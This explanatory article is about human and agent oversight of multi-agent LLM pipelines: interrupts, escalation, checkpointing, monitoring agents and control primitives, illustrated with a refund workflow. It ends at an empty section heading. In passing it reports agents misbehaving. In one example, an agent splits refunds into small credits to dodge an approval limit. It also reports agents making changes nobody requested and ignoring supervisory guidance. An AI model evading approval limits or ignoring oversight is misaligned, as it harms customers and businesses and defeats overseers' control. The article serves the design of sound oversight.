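# Interrupts and escalation in multi-agent pipelines supervised by people

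## Agent pipelines, interrupts and human supervisors

An agent pipeline is a chain of AI agents in which each works on the previous agent's output. Two mechanisms give the pipeline's human supervisor some control over it. An interrupt is a signal that stops a running stage before it finishes. Escalation means handing a decision to the supervisor instead of settling it among the agents. Most of the direct research on either mechanism dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it studies one agent working with one user, so its findings may not hold for pipelines.

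Each agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. This loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a step limit.

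Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes a simple way to combine several model calls. The developer splits the task into stages, each stage processes the output of the previous one, and programmed checks run between them. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) describes the same arrangement using whole agents instead of single calls. The orchestrator is the program or agent that starts the stages, passes work between them and can stop them.

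The example throughout is a shop where one person supervises three agents that handle refunds. An intake agent reads the customer's claim and summarizes it. An assessment agent reads the summary, applies the shop's rules and sets an amount. A payment agent pays it.

### How an early error spreads

Suppose a customer bought four chairs for $480 and one arrived broken. The intake agent misreads the letter and writes in its summary that the chairs arrived broken. The assessment agent sees only the summary, applies the rule that broken goods earn a full refund, and sets the refund at $480. The payment agent confirms that the amount matches the assessment and pays it. The customer should have received $120. The assessment and payment agents did their steps correctly but relied on the intake agent's mistake, so the supervisor sees a payment with a consistent file behind it.

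Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how such errors become harder to detect. They built a chain of four agents (researcher, analyst, writer, reviewer) that answered questions about company accounts, and planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the true figures, flagged 72.0% of them at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. Even an automatic comparison with the true figures caught 91.9% at the first stage and 67.1% at the last. The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios, because a wrong growth rate doesn't show the false figure it was calculated from.

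They then tried checks in different places. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% of the false figures survived into the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of early checking, because the final check could detect an error but could not send a correction back. The decline in detection from stage to stage is better evidence for checking early. In about a third of the cases that the handoff checks caught, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the right one. The agents ran on small models that are now old, and the planted errors were fairly large, so the percentages may not generalize.

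The assessment agent might miss the slip even if the orchestrator also gave it the customer's letter. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of handoff. They gave a receiving model all the evidence it needed to answer a question, then compared its answers with and without a message from an upstream model. Of 2,667 answers that the receiver got right alone, 297 (11.1%) were wrong when the message was present. In the worst combination of model and test, the share reached 32%. In 77 of the 82 reversals the researchers examined, the receiver had copied the upstream model's wrong answer. It did not help to tell the receiver to put the evidence first, or to have it answer on its own before it saw the message.

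The messages often help, so cutting them out is not a remedy. When the upstream answer was right, removing it lowered the receiver's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A note giving the exact location of an error helped most, a general warning helped less, and a note pointing to the wrong place didn't help. Gong and colleagues used single handoffs and questions with one correct answer, and nobody knows yet whether the same rates hold in longer chains or for open-ended work.

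Mistakes at the start seem to do the most damage. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) traced the vast majority of unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan in the first step. Whether a pipeline recovers depends partly on its structure. Jia and colleagues planted faults in three multi-agent designs, and according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) attributes recovery mainly to whether a later stage can work out the damaged fact again from the information it has. In the refund pipeline, that means giving the assessment agent the letter as well as the summary. Gong and colleagues' evidence suggests that this makes recovery possible but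 not certain, so the pipeline still needs someone who can stop it.

### Who stops whom

Three different events are called interrupts. In the first, a person stops an agent, as when the supervisor sees $480, remembers that a single chair costs $120, and stops the payment. In the second, an agent stops another agent, as when the assessment agent finds that the order number belongs to another customer and signals the orchestrator, which halts the payment agent. In the third, an agent stops itself and escalates, as when the intake agent cannot tell from the letter how many chairs broke and pauses to ask the supervisor.

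These events catch different errors. An agent can only ask about gaps it notices. The intake agent that misread the letter had no doubt about its reading, so it would never have asked, and someone else had to catch the mistake. Anthropic's data on Claude Code, its coding agent, are consistent with this. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The agent stopped itself most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its own stops increased faster with task difficulty than users' interruptions did. Claude itself sorted these reasons into categories, and the figures come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic acknowledges that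 the figures also don't show whether the agent asked at the right moments.

A pause to ask for permission and a pause to ask for information can look the same on the supervisor's screen, but they have different causes. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes software for running personal agents, distinguishes between them. When an agent tries to use a tool that requires consent, the software follows a rule that a developer wrote in advance. It halts the agent and sends the proposed action to the user, however sure the agent may be. When the agent lacks information, it stops itself to ask the user a question and receives the answer as if a tool had returned it.

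People also do different things after a stop. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, sort human contributions into giving information, giving feedback on errors, and taking control. An intervention is any act by the supervisor that changes a running task, and a correction is an intervention that tells the agent what it should have done. Stopping the $480 payment is an intervention, and writing "one chair broke, refund $120" is both an intervention and a correction.

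### Approving every action, or stepping in when something looks wrong

The supervisor could read every refund before it goes out, or let refunds go and step in when one looks wrong. Researchers call these positions "in the loop" and "on the loop". A taxonomy by Baum and Laux, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts, treats them as different in kind. The process produces nothing without the person in the loop, while a person on the loop stands outside a process that would run anyway and can prevent, modify or override its output. On this account, only the second is oversight in the full sense, because someone who approves everything out of habit has become just another step in the process.

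*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that becomes rubber-stamping as the number of decisions grows. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both name approval fatigue as a core weakness, in which users get used to the prompts and approve without looking.

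As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but users who no longer see approval prompts can't use them to refuse actions, so some of the additional interruptions may replace refusals. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users miss.

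A supervisor who relies on stepping in needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out. The $480 for the chairs is wrong but looks ordinary, while a $5,000 refund would stand out even if it were correct. The supervisor also has to stop the payment agent before the money leaves. The same work recommends combining approval and monitoring according to the stakes, for instance by requiring approval above a certain value and monitoring below it. Where the shop should set that value depends on how much of the supervisor's time and attention each escalation takes.

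### The andon cord

The idea that whoever notices a fault should be able to halt the work is much older than software. Toyota traces it to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, who in 1896 developed a loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. Toyota's car factories applied the idea through the andon, a board of lights that shows where on the line something has gone wrong. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026), by the management consultant Mark Graban, places the first one on an engine machining line, probably in the 1950s and apparently with a button instead of a cord. Ford's workers already had an overhead stop cord by 1931, but no known evidence shows whether Toyota took the idea from Ford.

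Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) describes what happens when a Toyota worker sees a problem. The worker pulls a cord, which lights a yellow lamp and sounds an alarm while the line keeps moving. A team leader then has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to come and help. If they solve the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. If they do not, the line halts at the end of the current work cycle, so that nobody else has to stop halfway through a job and perhaps make a new mistake. Only one segment stops, not the whole factory as popular accounts hold, because small stocks of cars between segments keep the others supplied for a few minutes.

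An andon cord does little good unless someone responds when a worker pulls it. Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* describes a visit to a Toyota plant with roughly one team leader for every eight workers. In 2007 the BBC reported that workers at a Toyota plant in Kentucky pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford plant in Michigan with similar equipment pulled it twice a week. The report attributed the difference to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) attributes workers' reluctance to the immediate negative consequences for whoever pulls the cord, who is identified by name, while the harm from keeping quiet comes later and falls on nobody in particular.

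Much of this carries over to a pipeline. Stopping between stages does less harm than stopping in the middle of one, and the boundary between stages is a natural place to save a checkpoint, a copy of the pipeline's state from which it can resume. Stopping early helps for the same reason as in a factory, where workers can fix a steering wheel at the end of the line but not a wiring harness deep inside the car. An interrupt doesn't help if the supervisor has no time to respond, just as pulling the cord doesn't help if there is no team leader to come. A small number of interrupts is weak evidence by itself that a pipeline is working well. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is good news only because Anthropic separately measured the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks, which doubled over the same period.

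The cord's timing does not carry over to software. A car moves down the line at a known pace, but the payment agent may finish before the supervisor has read the first line of the file. Software has no 5-to-30-second window unless a developer builds one, for example by holding each payment for an hour. An agent also has no job or reputation to protect, so a team leader's friendly manner, which matters a great deal at Toyota, has no obvious counterpart. Agents fail to pull the cord for other reasons. They often see only a summary of the work, while a factory worker sees the car itself, and some of the models that Gong and colleagues tested cited the right evidence but still followed the wrong message.

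The other large difference is memory. A worker remembers last week's fault, and a Toyota team leader is supposed to spend quiet periods looking for the causes of earlier calls. An LLM agent starts the next claim with the same model and instructions unless someone stores the correction and works out its scope, the situations the supervisor meant it to cover.

An interrupt can therefore go wrong at separate points, and evidence about one of them says little about the others. Three questions need answers:

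1. Does the right party interrupt at the right time, so that someone stops the $480 payment before it leaves and does not stop fifty correct ones?
2. Does the intervention help the task, so that the customer actually receives $120?
3. Does anything change afterwards, so that the intake agent reads the next letter about a broken chair correctly?

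## How a running pipeline is paused and resumed

To pause a pipeline, software has to stop a stage, save its progress, wait for a person's answer and then continue with it. The wait may last a few seconds or a weekend. The usual solution is to save a checkpoint, let the program end, and restart it when the answer arrives, and most of the problems with pausing come from the restart.

### One pause, step by step

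LangGraph is an open-source framework from the company LangChain in which a developer writes a pipeline as a graph. Each node is ordinary code, which may call a model, and the connections between nodes set the order in which they run. To add a pause, the developer calls the `interrupt` function inside a node.

Say the shop adds an approval node between assessment and payment. LangChain's *Interrupts*, the documentation page for the function, describes what happens next:

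1. The approval node calls `interrupt` and passes it a question, such as "Refund $480 for order 1182?"
2. The call raises an exception, the signal that programs normally use to report an error. The exception stops the node, and LangGraph catches it.
3. LangGraph saves the state of the graph as a checkpoint under a thread ID, a label for this particular claim.
4. Control returns to the program that started the graph, together with the question, which the program shows to the supervisor. The graph can wait indefinitely.
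5. The supervisor answers, and the program calls the graph again with the same thread ID and the answer.
6. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs the node again. This time `interrupt` returns the supervisor's answer instead of stopping, and the node continues.

The answer can be more than a yes or a no. If the developer allows it, the supervisor can reply with a new amount, and the payment agent then receives $120 instead of $480. Since version 1.2.12, the developer can also specify what form the answer must take, and LangGraph rejects any answer that doesn't match. Without that check, a typing error can enter the pipeline. The call that resumes the run must use the same thread ID, because a call with a new ID starts an empty run and leaves the old one waiting.

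### Fixed breakpoints

LangGraph also has fixed breakpoints, which always stop the graph before or after nodes the developer lists. LangChain recommends them for debugging and advises against them for human approval. A fixed breakpoint stops every claim, and the person who restarts the run does not pass an answer to the node.

An interrupt in the node's own code can depend on the claim. The approval node could stop only for refunds above $200, or only when the letter and the summary give different numbers of broken chairs. This would let a shop combine approval for large refunds with monitoring for small ones. The drawback is that a poorly chosen condition can let mistakes through. With a threshold of $500, the mistaken $480 refund would go through without review, while a fixed breakpoint would have given someone a chance to catch it.

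### How a refund goes out twice

When the run resumes, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its first line, not from the line that called `interrupt`, because the exception that paused the run also ended the node. Any code that ran before the interrupt therefore runs again.

Suppose a payment node refunds a customer $120, asks the supervisor whether to add a $10 voucher as an apology, and then records the answer. The first run sends the refund and stops at the question. When the supervisor approves the voucher an hour later, the node restarts from the beginning, sends another $120, receives the answer and adds the voucher. The customer now has $240 in refunds, and no part of the pipeline has reported an error. If the node then asked a second question, answering it would trigger a third payment.

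Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, ran 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, each with one approval pause. The node that raised the interrupt ran again in all 1,000. Completed actions in other nodes did not repeat, so the risk of repeating an action is confined to the node that raised the interrupt. In a separate test, an action placed before the pause ran twice in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph.

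Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK didn't repeat the action on resuming, because they store the results of completed work and reuse them. Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes, didn't repeat it either, because it records each finished action and reads the result from that record. Khan also found that pausing, cancelling or timing out a run often failed to stop other actions already under way.

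Restarting a node can do harm even if no money moves. If the node calls a model before it pauses for the supervisor's answer, the model runs again too and may produce a different amount from the one the supervisor approved. Nodes with two questions have another problem, because LangGraph matches answers to questions by their order. Suppose a node shows "How many chairs broke?" only when it finds no number in the summary, and then shows "Approve the refund?" The supervisor answers "1" to the first question. If the node finds a number when it runs again, it skips that question, and the "1", which Python treats as a yes, becomes the answer to the second.

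LangChain gives three remedies:

- Put the interrupt first and the action after it, so that a restart repeats only the question.
- Put the action in a separate node, which runs once the answer is in.
- Make the action safe to repeat, which programmers call idempotent. The payment agent could attach a unique refund number to each request, and a payment service that has already handled that number would return the earlier result without paying again.

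The order of steps needs extra care when a node in one graph calls another graph. If the inner graph pauses, both the outer node and the interrupted inner node restart from their first lines on resuming. A payment that the outer node sends before calling the inner graph would go out twice.

### Crashes and double answers

Reordering the steps prevents repeats caused by an interrupt, but not those caused by a crash. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks resume scripted workflows that contain no language model. In LangGraph 1.2.9, completed earlier work did not run again after an interrupt. But when Khan killed the program after LangGraph had saved a completed task's result, the task ran again, contrary to LangGraph's documentation. If a payment must go out only once, the step that sends it therefore has to be safe to repeat, wherever the interrupt is placed.

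No two of the frameworks behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. LlamaIndex Workflows repeated it or not depending on which of its documented methods the developer used, and one version of pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash mid-node. A developer who moves the refund pipeline from one framework to another can't assume that a pause that was safe in the first will be safe in the second.

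The supervisor's answer can arrive more than once. A second copy has no effect if it reaches LangGraph after the run has finished, but if several processes deliver the answer at the same moment, each one can carry out the approved action. In 36 of 40 test conditions every process did so, and in the other four the rate was at least 93%. A double click on "approve" could cause this if a website sent the two clicks to different servers. Khan fixed the fault by adding a gate that marks the answer as used in a shared database before any node runs, so that one process proceeds and the rest are refused.

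The opposite problem can occur when a supervisor changes their mind. When Khan answered a saved interrupt with "yes", then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no", LangGraph replayed the "yes". The tests used releases from the summer of 2026 and show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

Sometimes nobody knows whether an action happened. For example, a payment agent may send a request and lose the connection before any confirmation arrives. Trying again may pay the customer twice, but the customer may get nothing if the agent assumes the payment succeeded. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten kinds of fault into agents' actions on a single machine. The full set-up kept a record of actions, had the receiving system reject duplicates, and compared the record with what had happened. Over 200 crashes followed by a replay, this set-up repeated no actions,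 while each simpler set-up repeated 117.

When Xu disabled a part connected with the record, the setup lost track of all 170 actions in one test and recovered in 200 of 300 cases instead of all 300. A payment service that rejects duplicates is therefore not enough, because the pipeline must also be able to check with the service whether refund 1182 went through.

### When one of several agents pauses

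A thread ID identifies the claim, which is enough when only one agent is waiting. But the assessment agent might run two helpers at the same time, one to examine the customer's photo and the other to look up the order. If both stop with a question, each of the supervisor's answers has to reach the right helper.

Eino, a framework from the open-source project CloudWeGo, gives each interrupt an address that traces the path from the outermost agent to the exact place that stopped, as *Eino Human-in-the-Loop Framework* explains. The address for the photo question might be "assessment agent, photo agent, image tool, first call." The address stays the same from one run to the next. Eino uses it to attach saved state to the interrupt, deliver the answer, and show the supervisor where the question came from.

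The assessment agent collects its helpers' interrupts and adds its own state, such as which helper stopped. Eino then unpacks the bundle into a flat list of questions for the supervisor, each with an ID. The supervisor's reply pairs IDs with answers. If the checkpoints are in a shared store, the reply can go to a different machine from the one that sent the questions.

The supervisor may be able to answer only one question. If the reply covers the order but not the photo, the order agent continues, and the photo agent has to raise its interrupt again to keep its saved state. Developers who write their own agents in Eino must program this step themselves. LangGraph also pairs answers with interrupt IDs when parallel nodes pause together, but Eino's addresses show the supervisor which agent is waiting and which agent contains it.

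### Stopping an agent in the middle of a step

In LangGraph and Eino, pipelines pause at points that a developer chose in advance. But a supervisor who notices the $480 while the assessment agent is still writing wants to stop it immediately. AgentScope, a framework from Alibaba, supports this as "real-time steering". *AgentScope 1.0* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside signal cancels the agent's current step, whether the model is generating text or a tool is running. A developer-written function then handles the interruption, and can send a short standard reply or have the model respond to what the supervisor wrote.

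AgentScope can also record the interruption by keeping the unfinished text or tool result in the agent's memory, with a note that the user interrupted. If a tool was returning results in pieces, the pieces that arrived stay in memory with a notice that the tool stopped early. Suppose the assessment agent had checked two of a customer's five earlier refunds when the supervisor stopped it. When the agent resumes, its memory shows that three remain. Without the notice, the model might treat those two as the complete list.

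Keeping unfinished work is risky because the text in memory may contain the mistake that made the supervisor step in. In the tests of handoffs between models, receivers copied wrong answers even when they had the right evidence, which gives some reason to worry that a resumed agent will repeat its own mistake. The comparison is loose because those tests involved messages from another model, not an agent's own unfinished text. A supervisor would still do well to write "only one chair broke" and not just "stop", though the model may not heed either message.

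### Six kinds of interruption

Pausing is one of several ways a system can handle a doubtful action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which one component evaluates each action and four others enforce the decision through the network, the agent's identity, the machine it runs on and the data it can reach. The first component can interrupt in six ways, which Tallam calls primitives.

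| Primitive | What happens | Example in the refund pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The run stops until a condition holds or a time limit passes, then continues. | The payment waits while a second check of the order finishes. |
| Escalate | The decision goes to a person, a more authorized agent or an outside process, and the run waits for the reply. | The supervisor decides on the $480. |
| Narrow | The run continues with fewer permissions. | The payment agent can pay only this customer. |
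| Modify | The system rewrites the proposed action, and the run continues with the new version. | The system replaces $480 with $120. |
| Defer | The run waits for a condition until a deadline. If the deadline passes, the system decides again. | The refund waits for the warehouse to confirm a return. |
| Rollback | The run goes back to a checkpoint, and the system reverses what the run has done since. | The pipeline returns to assessment and cancels a voucher. |

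Pausing and deferring differ in what happens when time runs out. Under Tallam's definitions, a pause with a time limit ends with the run continuing, while a deferral ends with a new decision, often to escalate. A pause without a limit amounts to a refusal. If the supervisor is away, a refund paused with a time limit would go out when the limit expires, but a deferred one would not.

Pause, escalate and defer are the easiest to add to a pipeline. They need a checkpoint and a way to wait, which LangGraph and Eino already provide. Narrowing suits the payment stage, where a mistake does the most damage, but it requires permissions that can change during a run. Rollback is the hardest to add, because every action since the checkpoint needs another action that reverses it.

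Modify is convenient but somewhat risky because, by definition, the agent receives the rewritten action as if it were the original. The customer would get the right $120, but the intake agent's summary would still list all four chairs as broken, and any later stage that read the summary could repeat the mistake. A rewritten action should include a note of who changed it and why, much as AgentScope records an interruption.

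Tallam also discusses agents that issue refunds. If a person must approve refunds above a limit, an agent can avoid approval by issuing several smaller credits. Tallam therefore ties approval to the permission to pay out money, whichever tool the agent uses. This prevents the workaround, but taken literally it would send every small refund to the supervisor, so a shop would probably want to apply the limit to the total each customer receives.

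The evidence for this proposed design is limited to its core. Tallam built the judging component and simulated the agent and the four enforcing components. Permissions were correct in all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, and a judgment took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is fast enough not to slow a pipeline down. Tallam acknowledges that nobody has tested the complete design with live agents. Many frameworks also let outside software step in only when an agent is about to use a tool, so on those the system could not interrupt an agent while it was planning.

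### Replacing a run that is still going

Sometimes the supervisor doesn't want the old run to continue. For example, while the assessment agent is working through a long file, the supervisor writes that only one chair broke, and the orchestrator restarts the assessment with the new information. Usually it cancels the old request to the model and submits a new one. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cancellation is incomplete.

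Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server. Across 18 cancelled requests, 170 tokens (fragments of text) still reached the recipient because they were already in a queue. A new request could wait 3.2 seconds for the processor to finish part of the old one. The new run might then have to process the whole file from the beginning, even though the old run had already processed most of the same text.

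Their system, RETIRE, gives each attempt at a task a version number. Only the current version has authority, meaning permission to deliver output or to change anything the new run relies on. A replacement goes through five stages:

1. *Advance* makes the new version current, and the system rejects any further output from the old one.
2. *Fence* stops the old version from starting more work and closes its access to shared memory.
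3. *Align* finds the part of the old computation that is still valid, which is the part covering text that both versions have in common.
4. *Resume* starts the new version from there.
5. *Reclaim* frees the remaining memory later, while the new version is already running.

The old run loses its authority before the new run takes over its work, so the old run can't alter anything after the handover.

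In the main speed test, where 90% of the prompt stayed the same, RETIRE cut the time from the change of instructions to the first new token by a median of 17.1%, from about 1.13 seconds to 0.95. Stopping the old work faster gave a 5.6% reduction by itself, and reusing valid work gave 10.3%. RETIRE was no faster than vLLM's ordinary reuse of earlier computation when that computation was still in memory, but it recovered up to 6.87 times as fast when other tasks had pushed it out. Without interruptions, RETIRE slowed text generation by about 1%.

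The difference was larger when interruptions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of a coding agent's records, in which users interrupted 24 times across three tasks. With ordinary cancelling, the server delivered more than 40,000 tokens from abandoned runs, and only three of nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, it delivered no tokens from abandoned runs, and all nine final versions produced output. The replay kept the real timing but used artificial prompts. It measured how much current text arrived and did not check whether the tasks were done correctly.

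For the refund pipeline, saving a fifth of a second means little if the supervisor took two minutes to write the correction. Removing the old version's authority matters more, because it prevents the abandoned $480 assessment from reaching the payment agent after the new assessment has begun. RETIRE does this only for the model's output, so the software that runs the agent must handle outside actions. If the payment agent has already sent its request to the bank, changing the version doesn't cancel it. The shop could put the version number on each payment request and have the payment service refuse old versions, but this would work only for requests the service has not yet carried out.

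### What no pause can undo

A checkpoint contains only the pipeline's own state. If the supervisor restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the files again show the refund as pending even though the customer already has the money, and the pipeline may pay a second time. Before it continues, the pipeline has to check what happened after the checkpoint was saved, which is another reason to use the payment service's records instead of relying on the checkpoint.

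Some actions can be reversed by a second action. For example, the shop can cancel an unused voucher or reopen a closed order. Database designers have long built lengthy transactions as a series of small steps, each paired with a step that undoes it, a pattern they call a saga. Tallam adopts this pattern for rollback. Undoing a step gets harder when other agents have acted in the meantime. If a second agent has already accepted the voucher as payment for a new order, cancelling the voucher damages that order too. Tallam leaves open how a system should detect such conflicts.

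Other actions can't be reversed at all. A second email can correct the first, but the customer may already have read the first one. Tallam puts executed payments in the same class, since the customer may refuse if the shop asks for the money back. The design sorts actions in advance by whether the system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and it requires explicit permission for the last group, so payments are escalated before the money leaves.

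The developer also has some choice over when the irreversible step comes. The refund pipeline can read the letter, check the order, set the amount and draft the email without doing anything a rollback could not repair. If it makes the payment and sends the email last, after every check that might raise an interrupt, a stop at any earlier stage loses only the work done so far. This is harder when a check depends on the action itself, for example when only a failed transfer would reveal a wrong account number. Tallam considers the general problem of arranging agents' work this way unsolved.

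## How one agent interrupts another

A developer has to decide which agents can stop others. This can be the next agent in line, a separate agent that supervises the others, or every agent through a shared halt signal. In the refund pipeline, the assessment agent could interrupt the intake agent while it is still writing its summary, a fourth agent could monitor the whole claim and stop any of the others, or any of the three could freeze the claim.

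The choice affects which errors an agent can notice. The assessment agent sees the summary early but doesn't see the customer's letter. A supervising agent can read both, but this takes extra processing. A halt signal lets agents act on a fault but gives them no new information to help them notice one.

### The next agent in line

In most multi-agent systems, a model waits for a whole message before replying. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) presents HANDRAISER, a method that trains the receiving model to interrupt. The sender writes its message in chunks of 16 tokens by default. After each chunk, the receiver reads the conversation so far and outputs yes or no on whether to interrupt. If it outputs yes, the sender stops writing and the receiver replies; otherwise, the sender writes the next chunk.

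Each check takes a one-token answer, so checking very small chunks can use more tokens than an interruption saves. Checking a message of L tokens in chunks of c tokens uses L/c tokens, while an interruption saves at least c tokens. The interruption saves more than the checks use if c is larger than the square root of L, which is 16 for a message of 256 tokens.

Stopping a message early can also make the rest of the conversation longer, because the receiver may have to ask for what it missed. The payoff of an interruption therefore depends on the whole conversation:

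- *Change in cost* is the expected number of tokens in later messages with the interruption, minus the expected number without it, minus the tokens the sender no longer has to write.
- *Change in performance* is the expected task score with the interruption, minus the expected score without it.

An interruption has a net benefit if it reduces token use without lowering performance. Suppose an interruption saves 40 tokens but leads to an extra exchange of 90. Token use rises by 50, so the interruption has no net benefit even if the task still succeeds.

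The researchers estimated these values by sampling. They cut a message at different chunks and let the models continue the conversation ten times from each cut, with the receiver interrupting at random points. They then averaged the token counts and scores, and labeled a cut "yes" if it saved tokens without lowering the score and "no" otherwise. Finally, they fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, training them further on these labeled examples.

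Tests of HANDRAISER covered three tasks. In Text Pictionary, one model describes a word and another guesses it. In the second, three agents schedule meetings, and in the third, a moderator listens to a debate and picks one of two answers. With the smaller model, Llama-8B, as the listener, HANDRAISER cut communication cost by 24.3%, 23.4% and 48.9%, an average of 32.2%. Success rates stayed the same or rose.

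When Llama-8B was only prompted on when to interrupt, its success rate in Text Pictionary fell from 0.743 to 0.500, and token use rose from 346 to 461. HANDRAISER restored the success rate to 0.743 and used 262 tokens. The prompted models were too confident. In meeting scheduling, they interrupted after the first chunk 87.6% of the time, although a typical message was nearly four chunks long. In a separate test, GPT-4o usually rated its understanding as good or full even when its guess was wrong.

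Much of the saving is possible without interruptions. Asking the sender to be concise cut the cost by about 27% on the same average, though success was somewhat lower than with HANDRAISER in two of the three tasks.

HANDRAISER is designed to save tokens rather than catch errors. Its prompt includes an instruction to interrupt when the listener notices a mistake, but the training labels reward an interruption only if it saves tokens and the outcome is at least as good. An interruption that fixes a mistake but makes the conversation longer is labeled "no". An assessment agent trained this way might stop the intake agent as soon as it reads that four chairs arrived broken, and reach the incorrect figure of $480 sooner. A developer who wanted to catch errors would need different labels, such as ones that reward any interruption that raises task success.

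Even the trained listeners sometimes stopped a message just before the part they needed. In meeting scheduling, for example, some cut in after learning when a free slot began but before learning when it ended. When all three scheduling agents could interrupt one another, the average round shrank from 103 tokens to 64, but the number of rounds rose from 13.4 to 20.3.

### A separate supervising agent

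A supervising agent has no share in the task itself, so it can follow every stage. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, describe one called SupervisorAgent. Having a language model review every step would be expensive, so a filter made of ordinary code first selects the steps that need review. It looks for three things, in this order:

1. **Errors.** A tool or a piece of code has reported a failure.
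2. **Inefficiency.** The agent has made the same tool call several times in a row, or has reached a routine check. On the main test, the limits were five identical calls and every eighth step.
3. **Length.** A tool has returned more than 3,000 characters.

If the filter finds none of these, the agent continues without a review. Otherwise the supervising agent reads the task and the recent steps, and chooses one of four actions:

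- *Approve* lets the agent carry on, for instance because its repeated steps are making progress.
- *Provide guidance* adds a hint after the tool's result.
- *Correct the observation* replaces the result with a shorter or corrected version, and adds a note about the change.
- *Run a verification* has another agent check the facts or debug the problem, and adds its findings.

The reason for the review limits which of the four actions is available. Only an error can lead to a verification, and an overlong result can only be replaced. None of the actions ends the run. The agent continues with different information and a note that someone changed the result, whereas Tallam's "modify" primitive does not inform the agent of the change.

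Lin and colleagues added SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, an existing multi-agent framework, and tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use. Token use fell by 29.68%, from about 528,000 to 371,000 per question, including the supervising agent's own tokens. Accuracy stayed at 50.91%. Shortening long results accounted for about half of the reduction. Without error correction, accuracy fell to 47.88%, a difference of about five questions that could be due to chance.

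Shortening also lowered scores by a little over one point on a programming test and a reading test. The researchers attribute such losses to cutting too much. For example, the structure of a web page can look like clutter but help an agent navigate the page.

The filter would probably not have caught the broken-chair mistake, because the intake agent's summary was short, no tool failed, and nothing repeated. In the Smolagent version, a final report from one agent to its manager does trigger a review, but that review is meant to condense the report. A supervising agent can compare the summary with the letter only if a developer gives it the letter and a reason to check.

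Wink, a system at Meta (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), looks for a wider range of faults and does not make the agent wait. In a sample of about 43,000 runs of Meta's coding agents, classifiers found misbehavior in 29.2%. The agents most often failed to follow instructions (16% of runs) or to use a tool correctly (14%). They also made changes nobody had requested, or got stuck in loops.

At fixed intervals, Wink sends the record of the run to a model that checks for these faults while the coding agent keeps working. If the model finds one, Wink inserts written guidance into the agent's conversation, where the user does not see it. If an agent keeps rereading the same file, for instance, the guidance is to use the copy it already has. Because the agent does not wait for the check, the guidance can arrive late, and some agents had already recovered without it.

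Agents recovered in 90.93% of conversations where Wink intervened once and 79.07% of those where it intervened several times. Another language model judged recovery based on the next 15 steps. It checked whether the fault returned and whether the agent was making progress, but not whether the finished code was correct. The single-intervention group also tends to contain the easier cases, because a fault that returned would often have triggered another intervention.

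Nanda and colleagues got better evidence from a live experiment, in which they turned Wink on for half of the traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, tokens per session fell by 5.3%, and engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%. These improvements are small but real, and the figures include the many sessions in which Wink had no reason to act.

The researchers found that the agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of the cases without recovery. Ignoring a hint about a loop wastes some tokens, but a payment agent that ignores a warning sends the money. An agent that supervises payments therefore needs a stop that the orchestrator enforces, and the payment has to wait for the review.

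### A halt signal that any agent can send

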